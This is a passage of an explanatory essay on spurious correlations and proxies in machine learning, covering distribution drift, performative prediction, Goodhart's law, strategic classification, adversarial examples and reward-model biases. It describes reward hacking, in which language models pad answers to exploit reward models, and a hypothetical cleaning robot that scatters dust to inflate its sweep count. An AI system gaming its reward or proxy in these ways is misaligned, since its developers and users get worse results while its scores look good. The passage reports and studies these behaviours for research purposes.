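| 24 months | 72% | 83.5% | 88% |

Developers would do better with the proxy model if they plan to replace it after a year, and with the other model if they plan to run it for two. If they count the correlation as spurious once average accuracy falls below 88%, it is spurious over 24 months but not over 12.

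A model's accuracy over the first year also depends on how many cases each month has. If the system becomes more popular, so that month n has n times as many cases as month 1, more of the cases fall in the later months, when the proxy model is less accurate. Its accuracy over the year is then 87.7%, slightly below the other model's.

The deployment distribution for a period is a mixture of the monthly distributions, weighted by the number of cases in each month. The criterion doesn't set the length of the period. A very long period would make almost every correlation spurious. A sensible choice is the time until the developers can next replace the model, although systems often stay in use longer than planned.

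### Deployment that depends on the model

In the drift example, the correlation weakens at the same rate whichever model the developers use. But a model can also cause such a change. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) calls a shift caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour "auto-induced distributional shift".

Perdomo and colleagues (2020) developed a mathematical framework for this, called performative prediction. Instead of a single deployment distribution, it has a function D that gives a distribution D(h) for every model h that the developers might deploy. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, distinguishes two properties a model can have in this framework:

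- A model h is **stable** if no model has a lower error on D(h), the data that deploying h produces. Retraining on those data would give h again.
- A model h is **optimal** if its error on D(h) is at least as low as the error of any other model f on D(f), the data that deploying f would produce.

A made-up example shows how these can differ. A website predicts the chance that a visitor will click on a video and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. If the website predicts 0% for a certain video, 20% of visitors still click on it. Every 10 points added to the prediction add 5 points to the share who click:

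share who click = 0.20 + 0.5 × prediction

If the website predicts 40%, then 40% of visitors click, so the prediction is stable. If a click counts as 1 and no click as 0, the average squared error of this prediction is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. For any prediction h, the error is 0.20 + 0.1h, so the optimal prediction is 0%, even though a fifth of visitors then click. Hiding the video makes visitors more alike and so easier to predict. But the 0% prediction is not stable, since retraining on the resulting clicks would change it to 20%, then 30%, then 35%, and so on towards 40%.

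"Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, and hiding a video that people would enjoy may be bad for them. *Hidden Incentives* raises this concern about recommendation systems that developers judge by how well they predict clicks, since these systems could improve their scores by changing their users. It warns that a new training method can bring out this behaviour in a system that had not shown it before.

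In this framework, a correlation can hold when one model is deployed and fail when another is deployed in the same place. Suppose a side street takes 10 minutes with its usual traffic, plus one minute for every 50 extra cars an hour, while the main road takes 20 minutes. A navigation app that sends 50 cars an hour down the side street saves its users 9 minutes. If the app becomes popular and sends 600, the side street takes 22 minutes, and taking it no longer correlates with arriving earlier.

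A model can also strengthen the correlation it relies on. Suppose 60% of patients with a certain sign die even with intensive treatment. A model predicts that they will probably die, so doctors stop giving them the treatment, and 80% die. The sign now predicts death better. By the deployment criterion the correlation is not spurious, and under the permission claim the hospital could rely on it, although 20 more of every 100 such patients would die. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* identifies exactly which models do harm in this way while still predicting well. It also finds that when a model gets worse at separating high-risk from low-risk patients, this can be a sign that deploying it helped.

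### Agents that drive themselves off course

An agent's actions directly change the situation it faces next, whereas a prediction changes the world only if someone responds to it. The states an agent encounters therefore depend on its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the example of a program that learns to drive by copying recordings of a human driver. The dashboard has a light that comes on as soon as the driver brakes, and the program learns to brake only when the light is on. The program makes few errors on the recordings, because a driver who is braking at one moment is usually still braking at the next. But when the program drives, the light stays off until the program brakes, so it never starts braking.

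Braking and the light are still perfectly correlated in the deployed car, but the correlation between the light and the need to brake no longer holds. It would fail even if the roads, weather and other traffic were exactly as in the recordings.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a "latching effect", in which a robot that has begun to brake keeps braking because its past actions predict its next ones. The paper argues that such failures happen because the learner encounters different states from the expert, and that researchers have confused them with mistakes about causation.

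*LaWanle* (2026), a paper on why driving models struggle with simple turns, notes that when a program trained to copy human driving leaves the situations the human encountered, its errors compound. Suppose the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance at each step of making a mistake that takes it into an unfamiliar situation, and that it never recovers. It would get 0.1% of steps wrong on recordings of human driving, but on its own drive of 1,000 steps, it would be off course for an average of about 37% of them.

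Researchers test driving programs in two ways. An open-loop test replays recordings of an expert and measures how closely the program's plans match the expert's actions. A closed-loop test lets the program drive, usually in a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) points out that open-loop tests never expose a program to the consequences of its own actions.

The car's own recent motion is a proxy that works well in open-loop tests. A program can often stay close to the expert's path by continuing at the same speed and in the same direction, and *LaWanle* notes that a common measure of error on nuScenes, a collection of recorded drives, rewards this. *DriveE2E* (2025) tested five driving models in both open and closed loop, using a simulator with scenes based on real traffic. Its closed-loop results suggest that past motion alone is not enough for driving in complex traffic, although earlier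 work had found it did well in open-loop tests.

This is only partial evidence that the program's own actions broke the correlation, because the scenes in *DriveE2E* also include a wider range of driving behaviour than those in nuScenes. The researchers think open-loop tests are still informative when the scenes are difficult enough. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that newer open-loop scores that account for safety may track closed-loop performance better than simple distance errors do, but that they still rank some programs differently than closed-loop tests do.

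### Pursuing a proxy until it breaks

The driving program breaks the correlation by accident, but an agent that pursues a proxy may break it deliberately if that is the best way to get more of the proxy. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) gives the example of a cleaning robot that tries to maximize the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. In training, sweeping makes the floor clean, so the robot earns a high reward. In deployment, it discovers that it can scatter the dust back onto the floor and sweep it up again, and does so repeatedly.

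They call the robot "side-effect aligned" in training, meaning its pursuit of the proxy directly causes more of the target. In another of their examples, a robot tries to maximize the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor until it comes across a potted plant, then vacuums up the soil.

In the sweeping example, suppose a floor gets dusty ten times a day. A robot that cannot scatter dust can sweep a dusty floor at most ten times a day, and doing so keeps the floor as clean as possible. If the robot can scatter dust, and one round of scattering and sweeping takes five minutes, it can sweep a dusty floor 288 times a day, but the floor will be dusty much of the time.

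Suppose a second robot in the same home has the same abilities but pursues a clean floor. It has no reason to scatter dust, so the floor is cleaner on days when it sweeps up more of the ten messes. Someone who checked this robot's records would find that the correlation holds, and might conclude that a robot could safely pursue the number of sweeps. The correlation may therefore hold in deployment only for a system that does not act on it.

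A defender of the criterion can correctly reply that the relevant distribution is the one this robot would produce, but this makes the criterion harder to apply. Data from people or other systems can no longer show that relying on the proxy is safe. Developers have to observe or simulate a system that relies on the proxy and has the same options it will have in deployment. CoinRun agents learn from their own play, but nothing they do can move a coin. The cleaning robot also learned from its own actions, but in training it either had no way to scatter dust or had not discovered one.

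The example also shows why a proxy shouldn't be trusted just because it causes the target. Sweeping a dusty floor makes it cleaner in deployment, as it did in training, but the floor ends up no cleaner overall because the robot makes it dusty first.

### Three forms of Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe several ways in which optimizing a proxy can destroy its relation to the target. These three do not require an opponent:

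- **Regressional:** choosing the cases with the highest proxy values also selects for the error in the proxy.
- **Extremal:** optimizing pushes the proxy into a range where its relation to the target is different.
- **Causal:** intervening in the world changes the relation between the proxy and the target.

Their remaining category, adversarial, covers collapses caused by an agent with different goals.

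The regressional form happens whenever a proxy is imperfect. Suppose the proxy is the target plus an unrelated error, both normally distributed with mean zero and the same variance. The correlation between proxy and target is then about 0.71 among all cases but about 0.30 among the 1% with the highest proxy values. A case with a proxy value of 4 has an expected target value of 2. Choosing the case with the highest proxy value is still best here, because the expected target value rises with the proxy.

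In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the tail of the distribution of differences between proxy and target, which describes how often very large differences occur. They distinguish a weak version of Goodhart's law, in which optimizing the proxy too far is useless for the target, from a strong version, in which it does harm. Long tails make optimizing the proxy more likely to be counterproductive.

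Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the extremal form with instruments that understate wind speed once it exceeds the range they were designed for. Readings and wind damage may be closely related on ordinary days but not in a severe storm. They illustrate the causal form with a company that uses a map of wind speeds to decide where to build a large number of windmills, which can slow the wind enough to make the map wrong.

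In the causal form, choosing among existing cases can work even when changing a case does not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a program that scores answers to questions. Longer answers may be better on average because informative answers tend to be long, so picking the longer of two existing answers may work fairly well. But a system that learns to write for a high score can make its answers longer without making them more informative.

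The cleaning robot is mainly a causal case, because it makes the floor dusty in a way that did not exist in training. It is also an extremal case, because 288 sweeps a day is far beyond anything in the training data. Manheim and Garrabrant note that these forms often occur together.

### Monitoring and retraining

Developers may reply that they don't need to predict any of this, because they can monitor the system and retrain it when a correlation changes. Hardt provides a strong recent argument for retraining. He assumes that the average outcome is made up of a "stable signal" f*, which does not depend on the model, and the influence of the deployed model h:

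average outcome = αf* + βh

The developers retrain on the resulting data with a penalty δ on large predictions, which turns the current model f into

(αf* + βf) / (1 + δ)

If β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, repeating this leads to the model f* × α / (1 + δ − β), whatever model the developers started with. Any proxy in the first model that is not part of the stable signal gradually disappears.

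In Hardt's example, clicks on a website depend 90% on how the model ranks items (β = 0.9) and 10% on their quality (α = 0.1). Without a penalty, retraining takes 22 rounds to cut the model's distance from the final model to a tenth of its initial value. With a penalty of δ = 1, it takes only 3. This penalty also makes the final predictions about an eleventh as large as the stable signal, but they rank the items in the same order.

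The result answers a common worry that a model that strongly influences its own data will entrench its early mistakes. But the stable signal can differ from the target. If lurid titles attract clicks regardless of how the website ranks its videos, they are part of the stable signal, and retraining will preserve the model's reliance on them.

The model's influence may also vary between items. Hardt shows that the stable prediction for an item is then s / (1 − β), where s is the item's own stable signal and β is the model's influence on it. An item with s = 1 and β = 0 has a stable prediction of 1, while one with s = 0.8 and β = 0.5 has 1.6, so the item with the weaker signal ranks higher.

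The main results also assume that each round of retraining finds the best model for the new data, with no sampling error. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining can soon run into the same problem again, and that people use a suboptimal model in the meantime.

To check whether a model still performs well, developers need the correct answers, or labels, for new cases. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes tests that compare performance before and after deployment, which require labels from both periods.

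Without labels, developers can check whether the inputs or predictions have changed. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that such checks can raise an alarm when performance has not fallen. They can also miss a real problem. In the X-ray example, if position matches illness for 60% of each class instead of 90%, half the patients still lie down, so a check on how many lie down would not detect the change.

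A system's success can make its labels misleading. Doctors often predict a condition in order to prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond to its warnings and prevent the drop in pressure, the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

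Retraining on such data can make matters worse. Suppose 60% of a group of patients will have a complication without treatment and 20% will have it with treatment, and doctors treat anyone whose predicted risk is above 40%. A model that predicts 60% leads the doctors to treat the group, so only 20% have the complication. The retrained model predicts 20%, the doctors stop treating the group, and the rate returns to 60%. This cycle can continue indefinitely because no prediction for the group matches the rate that results from it.

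Recording who received treatment would help. Another solution is to withhold the model's output for some randomly chosen patients and measure its accuracy on them. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* says this allows accurate monitoring but raises ethical concerns once the model is part of standard care, since patients without a prediction may be at greater risk. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) offers a test of whether predictions are changing outcomes and suggests repeating it regularly because the answer may change.

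**Delay.** Labels also have to arrive in time. In the drift example, the proxy model first falls below 88% in month 9. If the developers switch to the other model as soon as labels show this, their average accuracy over two years depends on how long the labels take:

| Delay in getting labels | Months using the proxy model | Average accuracy over 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 89.1% |
| 3 months | 12 | 88.8% |
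| 6 months | 15 | 88.0% |
| 12 months | 21 | 85.4% |

A delay of six months cancels the whole benefit of using the proxy. The developers could switch sooner by extrapolating the decline, but with 100 labelled cases a month, the standard error of each monthly figure is about 3 points, so a loss of one point a month is hard to detect at first. For some outcomes the delay is much longer. A hospital that predicts whether breast cancer will return within five years must wait five years to confirm that a patient stayed free of it.

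Retraining can fix a website that has recommended the wrong videos for a month, but it cannot undo the harm to patients whom a hospital has failed to treat for a month. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends that laboratories set warning and stopping thresholds, suspend a tool when safety is at risk, and keep a plan for returning to an earlier version. It treats retraining as an option once someone has found the cause of a problem.

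These precautions depend on measuring the target itself. If the cleaning robot's owners only counted sweeps of a dusty floor, they would see the count rise from 10 a day to 288 and have no reason to stop the robot. They would need to inspect the floor. Developers often use a proxy because the target is slow or expensive to measure, which also makes monitoring difficult.

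## When someone tries to break the correlation

Unlike anyone in the cases so far, an opponent gains from the system's mistakes and will look for situations where the proxy no longer predicts the target.

When someone is trying to break a correlation, how often it failed in the past is a poor guide to how often it will fail in deployment. Suppose again that the coin has a one-in-a-million chance of being away from the right-hand end of a CoinRun level. A developer could reasonably ignore that risk if levels are chosen at random. But a rival who picks the levels and wins whenever the agent misses the coin needs to find only one level with a moved coin, and can then use it every time.

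The developer needs to know whether the opponent can change the proxy without changing the target, how much money or effort that would take, and how much the opponent would gain.

### The price of a book

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children do better at school if their parents own more books. A school could use this correlation to choose pupils, but parents who found out could fill the attic with unread books.

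Here is a version with made-up numbers. Half of a school's applicants would do well there. In every past year, the families of the children who would do well each owned 100 books and the other families each owned 20, so the correlation between books and doing well was perfect. The school announces that it will admit any child with at least 100 books at home. A place is worth £2,000 to each family, and the school cannot tell whether anyone has read the books.

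A family with 20 books needs 80 more. If books cost £5 each, that comes to £400, so the family buys them. Every applicant then has 100 books, the school admits them all, and its rule is right about only half of them. If books cost £30 each, the extra 80 would cost £2,400, so no family buys them and the rule is still right about every child.

In general, a family with a books will buy more to reach a threshold of t if

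price per book × (t − a) < value of a place

The break-even price is £2,000 / 80 = £25. By the deployment criterion, the correlation is spurious if books cost £5 but not if they cost £30, although the school's past records are the same in both cases and unread books never help a child.

The value of a place matters as much as the price of books. If that value rose to £3,000, families would buy books at any price below £37.50. The school's records come from years when owning books did not affect admission, so families had nothing to gain by faking. Even many years of these records cannot show what families will do once books count.

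### Strategic classification

Hardt and colleagues model this situation as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change his attributes at a cost. Acceptance is worth 1 to him and rejection −1, so he makes a change only if it gets him accepted and costs less than 2. Jury wants the decision to be correct for Contestant's original attributes.

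Because Jury knows the costs, she can anticipate how families will respond. At £5 a book, £2,000 buys 400 books, so a family that starts with 20 will meet any threshold below 420, and a family that starts with 100 will meet any threshold below 500. If the school asks for 450 books, the families of promising children spend £1,750 each to qualify. The other families don't buy the books, because qualifying would cost them £2,150. The rule is again right about every child, even though the price of books hasn't changed.

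But each admitted family has now spent £1,750 on books nobody needs to read. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) note in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that rules designed to resist gaming can be too strict and burden society.

Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can find a nearly optimal rule when costs are "separable". In the simplest case, each set of attributes has a value, and a change costs the increase in value, or nothing if the value falls. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this assumption unrealistic because moving between any two sets of attributes must then be free in at least one direction. For example, a family could swap £500 of books for a £500 piano at no cost, even though shops don't buy books back at full price. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard,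 which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

They also tested their approach on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They gave each of 15 attributes a rough cost of manipulation. A spammer can easily make a message longer or shorter, but removing the link to a website may defeat the purpose of the message. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one once spammers did even a small amount of gaming, including when the researchers deliberately gave it the wrong costs. The gaming was simulated, so the result doesn't show how real spammers would respond.

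A school could instead keep its rule secret. Hardt and colleagues call this unreliable because the rule may leak, outsiders may work it out from the decisions, and the law sometimes requires openness. They accept that some classifiers may perform well only when kept secret.

### Gaming and improvement

Hardt and colleagues judge people by their original attributes, so their model does not count real improvement. Miller and colleagues distinguish gaming, which changes only the prediction, from improvement, which also changes the target. They measure the improvement a rule produces as the target's average after people respond to the rule, minus its average before.

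Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Applicants learn about this and contribute more. If contributing builds skill, they become better engineers. But if skilled people just tend to contribute more, the extra contributions make applicants look better without improving their skill. The company's past data could be the same in both cases.

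Suppose contributors have scored 30 points higher than other applicants on a test of skill. If contributing raises a person's score by 30 points, the correlation will hold. If it has no effect, new contributors will score 30 points lower than the company expects. If it raises scores by 10 points, contributing is a cause of skill, but new contributors will still score 20 points lower than expected. The company therefore needs to know the size of contributing's causal effect on skill.

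Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule that leads people to improve requires causal knowledge. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule or correctly determine that none exists. For two directly linked variables, A and B, we could use it to look for a rule that improves B when people can change only A. If such a rule exists, A affects B; otherwise, B affects A. Repeating this for every link would reveal the direction of each one, which generally can't be determined from observational data alone.

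The proof assumes that changing a cause can always raise the average value of its effect. Miller and colleagues stress that they are not claiming the problem is insoluble, since experiments can provide the missing knowledge.

The deployment criterion was appealing partly because it seemed to let a developer check whether a correlation holds without asking about causation. The company can still do this after hiring, by testing the people it hired. But to predict whether the correlation will hold once applicants respond, it has to know how their responses will affect the target. So although the definition of "spurious" doesn't mention causation, the company needs causal knowledge to apply it in advance.

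This does not mean that developers should use only causes. The number of books is a reliable guide in the example when books cost £30, even though buying them does nothing for the child. Miller and colleagues also show that a rule based on an effect of the target can lead to improvement. In their model, practice (X) increases skill (Y), which increases some visible sign of skill (Z):

- Y = X + noise
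- Z = Y + noise

The paper's example is abstract, but suppose X is practice and Z is a sign of skill. The rule rewards only Z. If changing X doesn't make Z easier to change, people change Z directly and their skill stays the same. If changing both is easier than changing Z alone, people also practise more. With one cost function that fits the paper's formula, each person raises Z by 1 unit and X by half a unit, so skill also rises by half a unit.

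The company could also learn from how applicants respond. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) studies a decision-maker who does not know at first which features affect the outcome and uses people's strategic behaviour to find out. If the company rewards contributions and new contributors are no more skilled, it learns that contributing does not build skill, though it makes some bad hires in the process. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) focuses mainly on accuracy, not improvement, but it too says that handling causation requires some assumptions about the causal structure.

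### Patterns too small to see

An opponent can also attack an image classifier with adversarial examples, which are pictures altered in ways people cannot see. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that such attacks can exploit real correlations in the data.

They define a feature as any function that turns a picture into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks, scaled to have an average of zero and a variance of one. If the two possible labels are y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f can be:

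- **useful**, if the average of y × f is positive on ordinary pictures
- **robust**, if that average stays positive after an opponent makes the most damaging permitted change to each picture
- **useful but non-robust**, if the average is positive on ordinary pictures but negative after the most damaging changes

For example, suppose one feature has an average of 0.8 and another 0.3, and the opponent can shift either by 0.5 in the wrong direction. Their averages fall to 0.3 and −0.2, so the first feature is robust and the second is not.

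To find out whether non-robust features are enough to classify pictures, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set that looks mislabelled. They chose a new category at random for each picture in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They then altered each picture very slightly so that an ordinary neural network would put it in the new category, and changed its label to match. A picture labelled "cat" might still look exactly like a dog.

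They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It was right 63.3% of the time, while guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, every picture from one category received the same new label, so that all the dogs might become "cats". A network that learned from the visible animal would then call real dogs cats. The accuracy was still 43.7%. They repeated both tests on a restricted version of ImageNet:

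| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new labels chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new labels determined by the old ones | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The invisible patterns are therefore real correlations that hold in new photographs. By the deployment criterion, they are spurious if an opponent can reverse them, but not if the network is used only on ordinary pictures.

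One objection is that some visible information may have leaked into the altered pictures. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found a small effect of this kind when the new labels were random. Such leakage cannot easily explain the result of the harder version, where the visible features point to the wrong answer.

Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not use non-robust features. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call these "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of one network. They repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments and got similar accuracies, 62.0% and 33.4%. But when they used pictures altered to fool one network and not others trained the same way, the accuracies were only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

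Both weaknesses therefore exist, though Crawford and colleagues think they probably lie on a spectrum. The deployment criterion applies only to the first, because an opponent who exploits a bug can make the network fail without breaking any correlation it learned from the data.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, question whether non-robust features are truly useful. They compared ordinary training with three methods that learn from pictures without labels. On CIFAR-10, networks given only non-robust features kept as little as 31% of their accuracy on full pictures, depending on the method. With robust features, they kept at least 79%. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. Requiring features to be useful across training methods is stricter than the deployment criterion, since a developer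 who uses only ordinary training doesn't need features that work with other methods.

### Language models that judge answers

Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. An answer's length can be a useful proxy for that preference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) predicted human preferences better by adding four measures to a representation of the text: the answer's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the question. Using all four helped much more than using any one of them, so length alone doesn't account for the improvement.

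A model trained to get a high score can easily pad its answers. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) describes this as one of the most common and best-documented forms of reward hacking, in which a model scores highly without doing what its developers wanted. Training favours whatever raises the score, so it can exploit a reward model's weaknesses much as an opponent would, even if nobody intends it.

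*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested reward models, and language models used as judges, for five such biases: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and longer ones 60.1% of the time. People may like structured answers too, so these figures alone do not prove a fault. But for jargon and vagueness, the paper reported miscalibration rates above 50%. It also found that these features were unevenly distributed between the answers people chose and those they rejected, which allows a reward model to learn them as proxies.

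In *CARMO*, Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024) describe a student who asks for an analysis of Napoleon's influence on modern Europe and gets a superficial list, because lists had accompanied thorough answers in training. To prevent this, they have a language model write criteria for each question before it scores the answers. They report a modest 2.1% improvement on Reward Bench, a standard test of reward models. But a better score on a fixed set of answers doesn't show how well the method works when another model trains against it.

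### What the opponent is able to do

If an opponent could freely change anything, every correlation would be spurious, and the deployment criterion would be useless for choosing between features. The school's opponents could fake books, test results and references, and an attacker could replace every pixel of a photograph.

The usual reply is that the developer must state what the opponent can do. The definition of a robust feature already requires this, because it refers to permitted changes. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) sets an explicit limit on the size of those changes. In the numerical example above, the feature with an average of 0.8 is robust if the opponent can shift it by up to 0.5, but not if the limit is 0.9.

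Crawford and colleagues' results show how much the limit matters. They compared an ordinary network with one trained on attacked pictures. The limits below are on the change to each colour value, as a fraction of its full range:

| Largest permitted change | Ordinary network | Network trained on attacked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 87.8% |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 83.2% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 61.6% |
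| 16/255 | 0.7% | 14.2% |

The second network's accuracy falls to 1.4% at 32/255, so a developer who calls the network robust without giving a limit has said very little.

The second network is also less accurate on ordinary pictures, so it is the better choice only if attacks are common enough. It gets more pictures right overall if more than about 7% of them are attacked with changes of up to 3/255, or more than about 32% with changes of up to 16/255. But the developer cannot treat the share of pictures that are attacked as fixed, because attackers who find that an attack works have a reason to use it more often.

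A limit on what the opponent can change must also keep the correct answer the same. If someone changes a picture of a dog so much that it becomes a picture of a cat, a classifier that answers "cat" is right. Limiting the size of the change only roughly ensures that the correct answer stays the same. Rotating a photograph slightly can change many pixels by a large amount without changing the animal, so a real attacker might do something that the limit rules out.

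Gupta and colleagues raise a similar problem for the target. They prove that for any fixed list of criteria for judging answers, some possible measure of true quality is uncorrelated with all of them. So if quality could be anything, no fixed list would be safe. They present their theorems as an explanation of how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that such criteria perform badly in practice.

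Stating what the opponent can do turns much of the dispute into questions of fact, such as what a spammer can change and how much it would cost. The answers can go out of date. For example, a school that relies on books because they cost £30 each would have to check the price every year, and a shop that started selling them for £5 could break the correlation without knowing the school exists.

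## Sweetness as a sign of nutrition

Sugar is a good source of energy, and in wild plants sweetness is a sign of sugar. In *Is a “Sweet Tooth” Genetic?*, published in Sapiens, the anthropologist Stephen Wooding gives the usual account of why people like sweetness. A forager who could taste sugar could judge a plant with one bite before gathering more. Such foragers got more energy for less work and left more surviving children, so selection favoured an attraction to sweetness. Newborns still have this attraction, although many will grow up surrounded by soft drinks and calorie-free sweeteners.

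Writers on AI use the story as an example of a system that learned a proxy and went on pursuing it after the correlation broke. The terms map onto it like this:

| Term | Coin game | Sweetness |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The coin | Energy, or surviving offspring |
| Proxy | The right-hand end of the level | A sweet taste |
| Training distribution | Levels with the coin at the end | Foods that our ancestors encountered |
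| Deployment distribution | Levels with scattered coins | Foods that people encounter today |
| Shortcut | "Go right" | "Eat what tastes sweet" |

"Target" is only a manner of speaking here. The developers of an agent want it to get the coin, but nobody gave natural selection a goal. It is a process in which some variants leave more descendants than others. Anyone who uses the analogy therefore has to choose a target, and there are several candidates along a chain:

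sweetness → sugar → energy → survival and offspring

Each arrow means "is a sign of", and any of them can fail while the others hold.

Sugar causes both the sweet taste and the energy, just as age causes both bigger feet and better reading in children. Sweetness itself provides no energy, so its correlation with energy was spurious in the statistical sense from the beginning, but our ancestors still did well by relying on it.

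### Three ways the sign can fail

Sweeteners such as sucralose and saccharin break the link between sweetness and sugar. They activate the sweet receptor on the tongue but supply no energy. The receptor has several places where a molecule can attach, and *Sweet Taste Is Complex* (von Molitor, Riedel and colleagues, 2021) notes that substances with very different structures activate it, including some amino acids and proteins.

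**Surplus** leaves the link between sweetness and sugar intact. A sugary soft drink tastes sweet because it contains sugar, but the value of more sugar has changed. Von Molitor and colleagues put sugar consumption at 5 kg per person per year in 1800 and 70 kg in 2006, or about 14 g (55 kilocalories) and 192 g (770 kilocalories) a day. They describe the increase as a contributor to obesity and a main risk factor for type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular disease.

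A made-up formula shows how the same liking can help at one level of consumption and harm at another. Suppose the benefit of eating x grams of sugar a day is

x − x²/100

The benefit is greatest at 50 g of sugar a day. At 14 g, another gram adds about 0.7 units of benefit, while at 192 g it reduces the benefit by about 2.8. Always wanting more sugar is therefore an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law. A person with this desire does well at 14 g and badly at 192 g, while correctly identifying which foods contain sugar in both cases.

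Some plants produce **sweet proteins**, which, like sweeteners, taste sweet but supply little energy. Biologists think these proteins mimic sugar to attract animals that spread the plants' seeds. The plant benefits from the animal's error, much as a classifier's opponents benefit when it fails.

How much harm a failure does depends on the eater as well as the food:

| Situation | Is sweetness a sign of sugar? | Would more sugar help? |
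|---|---|---|
| Hungry forager, ripe fruit | Yes | Yes |
| Hungry ape, fruit with a sweet protein | No | Yes |
| Well-fed person, sugary drink | Yes | No |
| Well-fed person, diet drink | No | No |

The ape wastes its effort, but the person with the diet drink may be better off than the person with the sugary one, because the calories that sweetness used to indicate were no longer useful. So a correlation's failure in deployment can be harmless or even welcome.

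Human trials give this some support. In *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?*, Kowalczyk and Tworowska (2026) review the evidence on children and conclude that sweeteners may reduce energy intake when they replace sugar. They attribute this to the removal of sugar, which children only partly make up for by eating more of other things, rather than to any effect of sweeteners on appetite. The benefit may not last. Since 2023, the World Health Organization has advised against using sweeteners for long-term weight control, though its advice is conditional because the evidence is limited.

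### Brazzein and the gorilla

The fruit of the African plant *Pentadiplandra brazzeana* contains brazzein, a protein that tastes intensely sweet to humans. The sweet receptor consists of two proteins, T1R2 and T1R3, and an animal needs particular amino acids at two positions in T1R3 to detect brazzein. In *Potential arms race in the coevolution of primates and angiosperms*, Guevara, Veilleux and colleagues (2016) compared these positions in 57 primates and other mammals to investigate which primates can probably taste brazzein.

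Most catarrhines, the group that includes African and Asian monkeys, apes and humans, have the version that responds to brazzein. Most African primates can therefore probably be fooled into eating the fruit and spreading its seeds in return for little energy. Western gorillas have different amino acids at both positions. They eat a substantial amount of fruit, but nobody had observed them eating this one. Guevara and colleagues propose that the gorilla's mutations could be a counter-adaptation to the false signal.

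The evidence for this is suggestive at best. A statistical test found no sign that selection had favoured changes in T1R3 in the gorilla's ancestors. Such tests compare mutations that alter the protein with mutations that don't, and they can easily miss selection on just two positions. The result therefore doesn't rule out the proposal, but chance remains a possible explanation.

It is also unclear whether gorillas taste brazzein. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic analysis reveals novel insight into the molecular determinants of function*, found that western lowland gorillas have the amino acid threonine at the more important of the two positions. New World monkeys, which do not respond to sweet proteins, generally have threonine there too. In earlier experiments, replacing threonine with the human amino acid at that position was enough to make the mouse receptor respond to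 brazzein. This suggests that gorillas cannot taste it, but Wang and colleagues describe the gorilla's response as unknown.

Their lemur results show why they are cautious. The three lemur species they examined have the amino acid that usually goes with tasting aspartame, an artificial sweetener, but lemurs had shown no sensitivity to aspartame in behavioural tests. Reading a gene is therefore an unreliable way to find out what an animal tastes, and someone would have to offer gorillas brazzein to find out whether they taste it.

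A simple calculation suggests why most primates might keep a taste that brazzein can fool. Suppose a sugary fruit gives an ape a net gain of 30 kilocalories and a brazzein fruit costs it 5 in wasted effort. If q is the share of sweet fruits that contain brazzein instead of sugar, eating everything sweet pays as long as

30 × (1 − q) − 5q > 0, or q < 30/35 ≈ 86%

A receptor that didn't respond to brazzein would still help the ape, but only slightly if the plant is rare. At q = 2%, it would save an average of 0.1 kilocalories per sweet fruit. If the same mutation made the ape overlook more than about 1 in 300 sugary fruits, the ape would lose more than it gained.

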